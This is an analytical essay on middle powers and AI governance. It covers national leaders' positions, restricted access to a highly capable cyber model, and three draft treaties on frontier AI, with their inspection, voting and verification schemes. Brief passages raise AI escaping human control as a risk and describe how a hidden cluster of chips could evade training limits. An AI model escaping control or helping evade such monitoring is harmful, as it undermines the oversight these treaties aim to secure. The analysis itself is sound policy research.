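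South Korea and Japan have helped to write rules for frontier developers. At the end of the Seoul summit, South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, named safety, innovation and inclusion as the goals of AI governance and promised closer cooperation among safety institutes. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, went further by imposing safety duties for models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, the same threshold as California's. No Korean model was near that threshold when South Korea adopted it, but the duties could one day apply to the country's several large developers.

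Japan led the G7 in producing a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. In May 2024, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida launched a wider group of countries to support the code and spoke of confronting AI's "dark side", such as disinformation. Japan had influence over the code because it chaired the G7 in 2023, so its support is weak evidence of how it would treat rules written by others.

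India's main demand is access. Narendra Modi said at the Paris summit, which he co-chaired, that governance also means ensuring access for all, especially in poorer countries that lack computing power, talent, data and money. A year later, India's own summit shifted the focus from theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026). Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) quotes the declaration's principle that AI's promise is best realised "only when its benefits are shared by humanity". India asked for a fairer division of benefits but did not ask for lighter duties, perhaps because nobody had proposed heavy duties for it.

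Brazil has emphasised having a say in AI governance and not depending on others for access to AI. At the 2025 summit of the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva warned against letting AI become the privilege of a few countries. The leaders called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance. Brazil has one vote at the UN, like every other member, but it is not in the G7, and companies decide who can use their models.

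In a speech at Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, described dependence as a forced choice between "hegemons and hyperscalers", the second being the companies that run the largest data centres (RUSI, *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*). The University of Bath's *The UK and Canada* places his call for middle-power coordination in the wider context of economic coercion. Carney wanted coalitions that form "issue by issue", a phrase that William Hague (2026), a former British foreign secretary, has adopted. Such coalitions could include an AI agreement, and a country could join some arrangements while declining others.

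At the Paris summit, Macron called for less red tape while promoting trustworthy AI, according to DW. Less regulation would help the French AI company Mistral grow, which would make France less dependent on American suppliers.

These are mostly public speeches, in which leaders have reason to present national interests as principles. They may ask for access because they want to build a rival industry, or for a say because they want to cause delay. Officials may also object to obligations privately. Still, if unequal duties were already a serious obstacle, at least a few leaders would probably have said so publicly, as Indian and Egyptian governments did about the NPT for decades. Middle-power leaders have had less reason to complain, because existing rules for frontier AI put most duties on American and Chinese companies.

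### Who could use the most capable cyber models

Access became a more urgent concern in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It considered the model too dangerous for public release and instead gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems first.

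Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026) lists 12 partners, mostly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 unnamed organisations as early recipients of Anthropic's model. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, also had access. The EU was offered access after talks with Anthropic, and OpenAI gave the European Commission access to its own model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. In early June, most other governments and central banks had access to neither model.

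Of the two outsiders that got early access to the model, Britain had specialists who could test it, and the EU had a large market and the power to regulate that market. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that access depended on bargaining power as well as need. A central bank in a poorer country may have had older software and fewer engineers than the European Commission, and so needed more help.

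Anthropic's restriction was itself a safety measure, and it both helped and harmed the excluded countries. Indonesia was safer because criminals could not use the model, but its government also could not use it to find weaknesses before someone else did. The arrangement resembled the Australia Group's control of chemical exports more than the NPT's two classes of members, because suppliers decided whom to trust and denied access to countries that had broken no rule.

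Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in June, shortly before the American directive that temporarily cut off foreign users. Governments that had just gained access learned that Washington could take it away. Some allies that did not object to testing rules for American companies now had a reason to worry about how Washington might use such rules.

Middle powers had no agreement to reject in protest, so the episode shows what they fear losing but not what they would refuse. Chatham House describes concern about a world in which most governments depend on American firms for their cybersecurity. A treaty that required companies to withhold dangerous models would add to that concern unless it also settled who could use them for defence.

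### Pax Silica and China's organisation

Pax Silica is an American-led effort to secure the supply of minerals, chips, computing and AI models. It offers some evidence of what middle powers will accept when a leader sets the terms, though it isn't an AI safety regime. Japan and South Korea joined early, and India signed during its own summit in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026). India had rejected the NPT as discriminatory for more than half a century. Pax Silica did not formally divide its members into two classes, and it promised India a place in a valuable supply chain.

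France at first opposed the EU's participation, but the EU joined in late June 2026. Brookings treats the disagreement as a sign of European fragmentation. France has long wanted Europe to rely less on the United States, so concern about dependence is a more likely reason for its opposition than unequal obligations. The American directive on foreign access came the same month the EU joined. EU members may have concluded that they were safer inside an American group than outside it, or the timing may be a coincidence.

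China launched its World AI Cooperation Organization the following month. Kazakhstan joined it and also signed Pax Silica, which suggests that some governments would rather not choose between the two, though Washington may make them. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling recipients that Pax Silica was incompatible with membership of "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. The draft did not name China, and Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

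If Washington did enforce such a condition, a state could stay out of an AI agreement because of who sponsored it, even if it found the terms acceptable. Kazakhstan, for example, might decline a Chinese-led safety agreement to keep its place in an American supply chain. An observer who knew only that Kazakhstan had not joined could easily mistake its response to pressure for a protest about fairness. A safety agreement that both Washington and Beijing supported would avoid this problem.

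### How analysts interpret the responses

Research institutes wrote a good deal in 2026 about what middle powers should do. Their papers mainly offer strategic advice, so they are more useful for understanding governments' options than for explaining why governments acted as they did. Most of the advice concerns access and dependence. This focus fits the governments' own statements, but it may also reflect what the institutes chose to study.

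Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four strategies. A country can specialise in something others need, as the Netherlands has with chipmaking machines. It can align with one superpower, as the United Arab Emirates did by joining the American Stargate data centre project in return for privileged access. It can share resources with other countries, as EU members do. Or it can hedge by combining several suppliers, as Japan does. Chatham House warns that an aligned country may have to adopt its patron's standards and may lose access to the other superpower's technology. Such a country might sign or reject an AI agreement mainly because its patron did.

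The institutes disagree about how middle powers should use their position in the supply chain. Winter-Levy and colleagues think leverage at a chokepoint is valuable in almost every future they consider, and most valuable if AI advances quickly and the best models stay far ahead of cheap ones. Washington would find it harder to cut off a country that supplied something essential. Brookings argues that Europe, Japan and South Korea should not use their memory chips and lithography machines to apply pressure, because this would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid. It prefers making the mutual dependence more visible to encourage restraint.

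Canada's successful threats in 1975 give some support to Winter-Levy and his colleagues, but neither Italy nor South Korea could easily retaliate. The United States could answer a Dutch or Korean threat by restricting access to processors and cloud services, or by casting doubt on its commitment to defend them. Chokepoints therefore seem more useful for securing a seat or a guarantee of access than for forcing the United States into a treaty.

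Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only after a crisis. It recommends preparing agreements in advance so that governments and institutions are not ["locked out"](Chatham House) of the arrangements that follow.

In a crisis, the leaders might write the rules in weeks, and a country that had not prepared a position would have little say in them. This concern would apply even if every country had the same duties.

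### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain is now seeking the kind of agreement it found missing in Paris. In September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly that AI would be at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He wanted a single set of global principles and standards. Hours earlier, Trump had told the same assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme to control the technology, as Stan (2026) reported in *'Rise to this moment'*. Alongside his call for global rules, Burnham announced an AI defence partnership with the United States.

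Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that no country could deal with these challenges alone and that the government would legislate wherever necessary (Narayan (2026), *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). The AI Security Institute is to help shape the technical standards. That would give Britain more influence than its share of the world's computing power would suggest, which may be part of the plan's appeal.

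Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), also from October, discussed British leadership among middle powers. In December, Krasodomski's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argued that Britain could use the G20 to lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but that it needed the United States and China on board. Britain has an interest in rules for frontier developers because it is exposed to their models and its best-known AI laboratory, DeepMind, has belonged to Google since 2014. The heaviest duties would fall on American and Chinese companies, and the US government has already refused.

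## Whether treaty design can make unequal AI obligations acceptable

Governments have mostly addressed AI safety in declarations, but researchers have drafted treaties with thresholds, inspectors and penalties. Three of these drafts divide burdens and power among states very differently. No government has adopted any of them, so the best available test of whether states would accept their terms is to compare them with terms that states have accepted or refused in other treaties.

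### Three proposals

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes the mildest of the three, a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers could train a model above a compute threshold only while auditors found its risks acceptable. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models in countries such as Britain and Japan, would examine the model at intervals during training. If they found the risk too high, member states would have to make sure the developer paused. Accredited private firms would audit the developer's security and management.

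The proposed treaty has no fixed compute threshold. Earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10²¹ FLOP, which would bind many university laboratories, to 10²⁵ FLOP, which would bind a handful of middle-power developers. The safety institutes would set and revise the threshold, so countries with an institute would have a say. When the proposal appeared, these included Britain, Japan, France, Canada and Singapore, but China had no official national institute. The proposal also lacks a rule for settling disagreements among the institutes. They might have to take one another's results on trust, because a government may let only its own institute see the inner workings of its companies' models.

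A much stricter proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks, because they think it could cause human extinction. Their draft forbids training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European Union's threshold. Developers would need approval for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and could add at most 10²³ FLOP of further training to existing models. The draft also restricts research into better training methods.

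These limits would affect far more than today's leaders. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral and Aramco have each trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which the limits would stop them from doing again. Anyone who owned more AI computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a declared building open to inspectors.

An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. A technical body could propose new thresholds, and its head could change them for thirty days in an emergency, but either council member could veto a lasting change. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve in person every training run above 10²² FLOP. A South Korean university would therefore need American and Chinese consent to train a model with a thousandth of the computation that triggers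 the EU's heavier duties.

Control over supplies might worry middle powers even more. The Netherlands could not sell a chipmaking machine to South Korea unless the United States and China both agreed, even if all four countries were members. The council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The Netherlands and South Korea would thus hand their main source of leverage to the United States and China.

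The third proposal starts without the leaders. Its premise, set out in *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, is that a middle power can neither win a race to superintelligence nor stop a superpower from running one. Such a state might ally with a superpower and hope it wins, a strategy the paper calls "Vassal's Wager", but this fails if the superpower loses control of its AI.

A coalition of middle powers would instead restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders, and imports of outsiders' AI services. As an outsider's research crossed successive agreed red lines, members would move together from trade limits to sanctions, embargoes and full economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence. The coalition could borrow the MIRI draft's articles on training, chips and research, but would have to rewrite the parts that give special powers to American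 and Chinese inspectors.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. The EU, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada and Australia together produce roughly 30 per cent of world output but have only about 9 per cent of the population. To meet the population threshold, they would need India, or several countries the size of Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. India could therefore demand large concessions for joining.

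| | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | MIRI draft | Middle-power agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Developers above a threshold still to be set | Everyone in member states who trains models above 10²² FLOP, owns large chip clusters or does restricted research | Member states, and their developers under whatever verification system they adopt |
| Who inspects | Safety institutes, private auditors and perhaps an international body | A technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | Still to be decided |
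| Who can change the threshold | Safety institutes | The technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | Still to be decided |
| What non-members lose | Nothing specified | AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and possibly cloud services; they also risk sanctions or attack | AI hardware, software and sales of AI services to members, then wider trade |

### Sharing the benefits

An agreement could offer middle powers access to models, computing power or research in return for accepting limits. Scholefield and colleagues consider benefit sharing and trade the most promising incentives for joining.

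The most successful precedent is probably the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Developing countries got ten extra years to meet its limits, and in 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every UN member now belongs, despite the unequal obligations.

AI benefits would be harder to guarantee. A refrigerator factory that received money for new equipment kept the equipment, but a government that received access to a foreign model would depend on the supplier to keep it running. The American order of June 2026 showed how suddenly access can end. Handing over the model itself would remove this dependence but also spread the capabilities the agreement was meant to control. Nuclear suppliers faced a similar choice between selling fuel and selling enrichment plants.

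Scher and colleagues suggest attracting members with security and access to AI infrastructure, but their draft text mostly offers permission to keep using chips and existing models under supervision. That permission is valuable to Japan, which has many chips, but much less so to Kenya.

A treaty would also have to compete with private deals. Chatham House notes that the United Arab Emirates used its capital and energy resources to bargain for access to American models. A state with that much to offer has little need for a shared pool, so general benefits may appeal most to the countries whose participation matters least. For countries whose participation matters more, a promise that suppliers must give a year's notice before cutting off access might be worth more than extra computing time.

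### Inspecting leaders and followers alike

Equal inspection would remove one of the main grievances about the NPT. The MIRI draft requires it in principle, but allows lighter physical access at sensitive sites such as military data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this exception could hurt the agreement if states saw it as unfair. The United States and China probably have most of these sites, so the exception would resemble the one in President Johnson's 1967 offer.

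The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) shows that large powers can accept the same inspections as everyone else. But its inspectors visit an ordinary chemical plant perhaps once in decades, whereas the MIRI draft would keep inspectors in data centres continuously. A closer precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of each other's designated missile plants around the clock and weigh the vehicles that came out, but did not let them go inside.

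That treaty also shows when middle powers will accept unequal inspection. Britain, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands let Soviet inspectors visit American missile bases on their territory, and got no right to inspect Soviet sites in return. But their ally, the United States, could inspect those sites, and the treaty removed missiles aimed at them. India has no formal alliance with either member of MIRI's council, so it would have to rely on two governments that have no obligations to it.

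The MIRI draft's rules for surprise inspections are less equal than those of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), on which Scher and colleagues modelled them. Under the CWC, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's 41-member council vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China must both agree to an inspection, so each could block an inspection of itself. Adopting the CWC rule would be a simple improvement for every other member, but the United States and China might refuse to sign if they could not protect their secrets.

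### A vote on thresholds

A middle power may care more about who can change a threshold than about where it starts, since lowering it could suddenly bind the country's companies. Scher and colleagues compare their council to the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). But that board has 35 members and no vetoes, and it reserves seats for countries that are advanced in nuclear technology, including the production of raw materials. A similar rule for AI would give seats to the Netherlands and South Korea even if the founders objected.

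The Montreal Protocol has a procedure better suited to changing thresholds. Its parties can vote to tighten the limits on a chemical it already covers, and the decision binds all of them if it wins a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries and most of the other parties. An AI agreement could similarly require changes to its thresholds to win a majority of the states with frontier developers and a majority of the states without them.

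The first group has only two states, so a majority requires both, and the United States and China would each keep a veto. The middle powers would also gain a veto, which they could use to stop the leaders from lowering a threshold to cover foreign competitors or raising it to exempt the leaders' own companies. They could not force the leaders to accept stricter limits.

The ozone precedent is weaker than it looks because the parties have in practice changed those limits by consensus, so nobody knows whether a large country would have obeyed after losing a vote. Chemicals also change slowly, whereas some researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues cite want to revise AI thresholds every couple of months. The MIRI draft's thirty-day emergency changes would work here if the wider membership, rather than the council, then had to confirm them.

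### Ending or relaxing the limits

An unequal rule is easier to accept if it will end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed treaties on nuclear arms, warships, biological weapons, climate and ozone, and found none that defines a goal that would end the treaty once met. Instead, they mostly explain how a dissatisfied state can leave.

Finke recommends that a cap on training last five years, while a new organisation works out the conditions for raising it. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them in time, they could extend the cap for two years or let it lapse.

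A fixed term would let middle powers refuse to renew the agreement, which is leverage that non-nuclear states gave up in 1995 when they agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. But a leading AI state that wanted to resume the race could also refuse, or wait for the term to run out. Finke notes that developers who expected the cap to lapse could spend its last years preparing. The state with the most data centres would then gain the most when the cap ended.

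The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the closest precedent for an unequal limit with an end date. It allowed Japan three tons of large warships for every five it allowed the United States and Britain each. Any party could end the treaty with two years' notice, but no earlier than the end of 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934, after failing to win equality with the other two. The end date probably made the ratio easier to accept in 1922, but it did not settle what would replace it.

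Finke thinks conditions should above all capture whether AI has really become safer, even if that makes them harder to verify. A middle power might well prefer conditions that are easier to verify but less accurate, because an accurate but vague condition leaves the decision to whoever has the most experts. Non-nuclear states have already spent decades arguing over an undated promise to pursue disarmament. A panel with members from several regions would help, though governments could still reject its findings.

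Withdrawal rules can also be unequal in effect. Finke would let a state withdraw with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data centre. The MIRI draft requires twelve months and makes the departing state give up or disable its large chip clusters, a condition for which Scher and colleagues found little precedent. The other parties could probably enforce this condition against Canada, but it is hard to see how they would enforce it against the United States.

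### Penalising non-members

A country that stayed out of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would gain some of the safety without taking on any of the duties. It might also attract developers who wanted to avoid audits. Penalties would make staying out less appealing.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's trade limits helped win over American industry, but the Montreal Protocol is again the closer parallel. Its parties restricted trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with non-members. The protocol could not take effect until countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so a country that stayed out stood to lose most of the market.

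MIRI's coalition would have a similar advantage, since it would start with the two leading AI powers. A middle-power coalition would start with as little as a fifth of the world economy and perhaps no leading developer. It could withhold chipmaking machines and memory chips, but the United States could retaliate against its members one at a time until some left. One suggested remedy is a heavy penalty for members that defect, but that would also make governments more nervous about joining.

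The plan's drafters admit that timing is crucial. A superpower that believed superintelligence was close might accept enormous economic losses to get there first.

Both plans also allow for force. The MIRI draft permits members, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb facilities working towards superintelligence, and asks other members not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite precedents including the American-led bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American attacks on Iran in 2025. In each case strong states attacked a weaker one. Brazil or Indonesia could reasonably assume that nobody would bomb a data centre in Virginia, and so that the clause applied mainly to countries like themselves.

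### Whether a small club should start

Scher and colleagues argue for starting with the United States and China because no agreement would work without them. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. If both stopped and nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, developers in another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. A council of two could also change the rules faster than a large conference.

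MIRI adds that an agreement need not be universal, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could restrain outsiders. MIRI's *The Coalition* argues that rivals can cooperate under a serious threat, citing the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, who suspended their civil war to fight Japan, and the United States and Iran, which both fought Islamic State in Iraq. But in those cases the enemy had already attacked, and the Chinese parties resumed their war after Japan's defeat.

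The main objection is that founders tend to keep their privileges, as the five nuclear-weapon states have done. MIRI's council could admit new members only if both founders agreed, and neither has an obvious reason to share its veto.

The MIRI draft's amendment process is more unequal than the NPT's. An amendment to the NPT binds only the states that ratify it, and Brazil and Egypt have been free to refuse the Additional Protocol. Under the MIRI draft, the council could amend the agreement for all members on its own and ignore other members' recommendations. A middle power that joined would be accepting whatever obligations the United States and China later agreed on.

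*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise predicts that proposals for an international agency or a research monopoly will face some of the obstacles that have long hindered international control of atomic energy. It recommends a more modest first step, bringing Chinese experts into existing AI safety forums.

Some writers would rather have middle powers act first. Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* argues that they must, because both superpowers have put national advantage ahead of cooperation. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, recommends partnerships among countries with complementary strengths. Forethought, a research group, gives nearly the opposite advice, which is that middle powers should help the United States beat China and use its need for them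 as leverage. This might get a country better access to AI, but it would strengthen one side in the race that a safety agreement is supposed to stop.

Middle powers acting alone could write fairer rules, but they could not supply the restraint that would make those rules worthwhile. A club of two could supply it, but other countries might not gain a share of control later. Small clubs have a mixed record on this. The Australia Group has grown from 15 countries to 42 because its members can admit states with suitable export controls. The NPT's group of recognized nuclear-weapon states could not grow because the treaty limits it to countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. An AI council could avoid being closed in this way by publishing its admission test at the start. For example, it could offer a seat to any treaty member that hosts a certain share of the world's AI chips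 or makes equipment that the others cannot replace.

Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual route, in which the two leaders first exchange information and notify each other of large training runs. Other countries would then voluntarily make disclosures in the same format. Middle powers would have to do little in the early years, but many of the technical rules would already be written when the binding limits took effect.

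### Checking chips and data centres

Unequal terms would be easier to accept if a middle power could see that the leaders were complying. AI computing is fairly easy to monitor because a few companies make the chips and large data centres are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues estimate that intelligence agencies could detect a site with about 10,000 H100 chips by its size, heat and power supply. At a site with 100,000 chips, the chips alone draw 70 megawatts.

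How useful this is depends on the threshold. The times below use Scher and colleagues' assumption that each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

| Number of H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |

A developer secretly breaking a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would need either several years or a site that satellites could probably see. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could break MIRI's lower limit in under two weeks. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, enough for at least a hundred such clusters. Enforcing a strict limit therefore requires sales records, informants and searches of small sites in many more countries. A high limit confines most of the checking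 to the leading AI countries, but it allows more dangerous models.

Inspectors must not only find the chips but also learn what they are being used for. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables can make large-scale training impractical. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use, and repeat a sample of declared jobs to check that the results match. All this is possible with people on site. Remote checks would be less intrusive, but they need chips whose reports stay accurate even when the owner tries to tamper with them.

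Such chips were not ready in 2025. Aarne, Fist and Withers had estimated in 2024 that mechanisms able to resist a government cheating in secret would take two to five years to develop. Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress by November 2025 and applied the same estimate from then, so the mechanisms would be ready between late 2027 and late 2030. Fitting them to existing chips would take another year or two. In December 2025 Nvidia was developing optional software that could show which country a chip was in, but a chip's location does not reveal what it is computing. In 2026 Finke still assumed that the parties to an agreement would have no technical way to halt one another's training. That October, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* still left open whether members could verify an agreement and whether they would tolerate the monitoring.

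The task has also become harder. Scher and colleagues focused on training because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to advance AI research much on their own. Leading developers now use AI for a growing share of their research, so inspectors might also have to check what finished models are working on. Such checks would expose far more commercial and military secrets than counting chips would, and Scher and colleagues were unsure how difficult they would be.

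Better technology would reassure a middle power only if it received the results. The MIRI draft requires the technical body to give everything it learns to the United States and China, but gives no other member the same right. The nuclear test ban's monitoring network, by contrast, sends data to every signatory. AI inspectors could not publish everything they saw in a data centre, but they could give all members the same summary of each inspection and the same list of unresolved questions. Countries without specialists would need help interpreting this information, perhaps from the regional safety institutes that Scholefield and colleagues mention.
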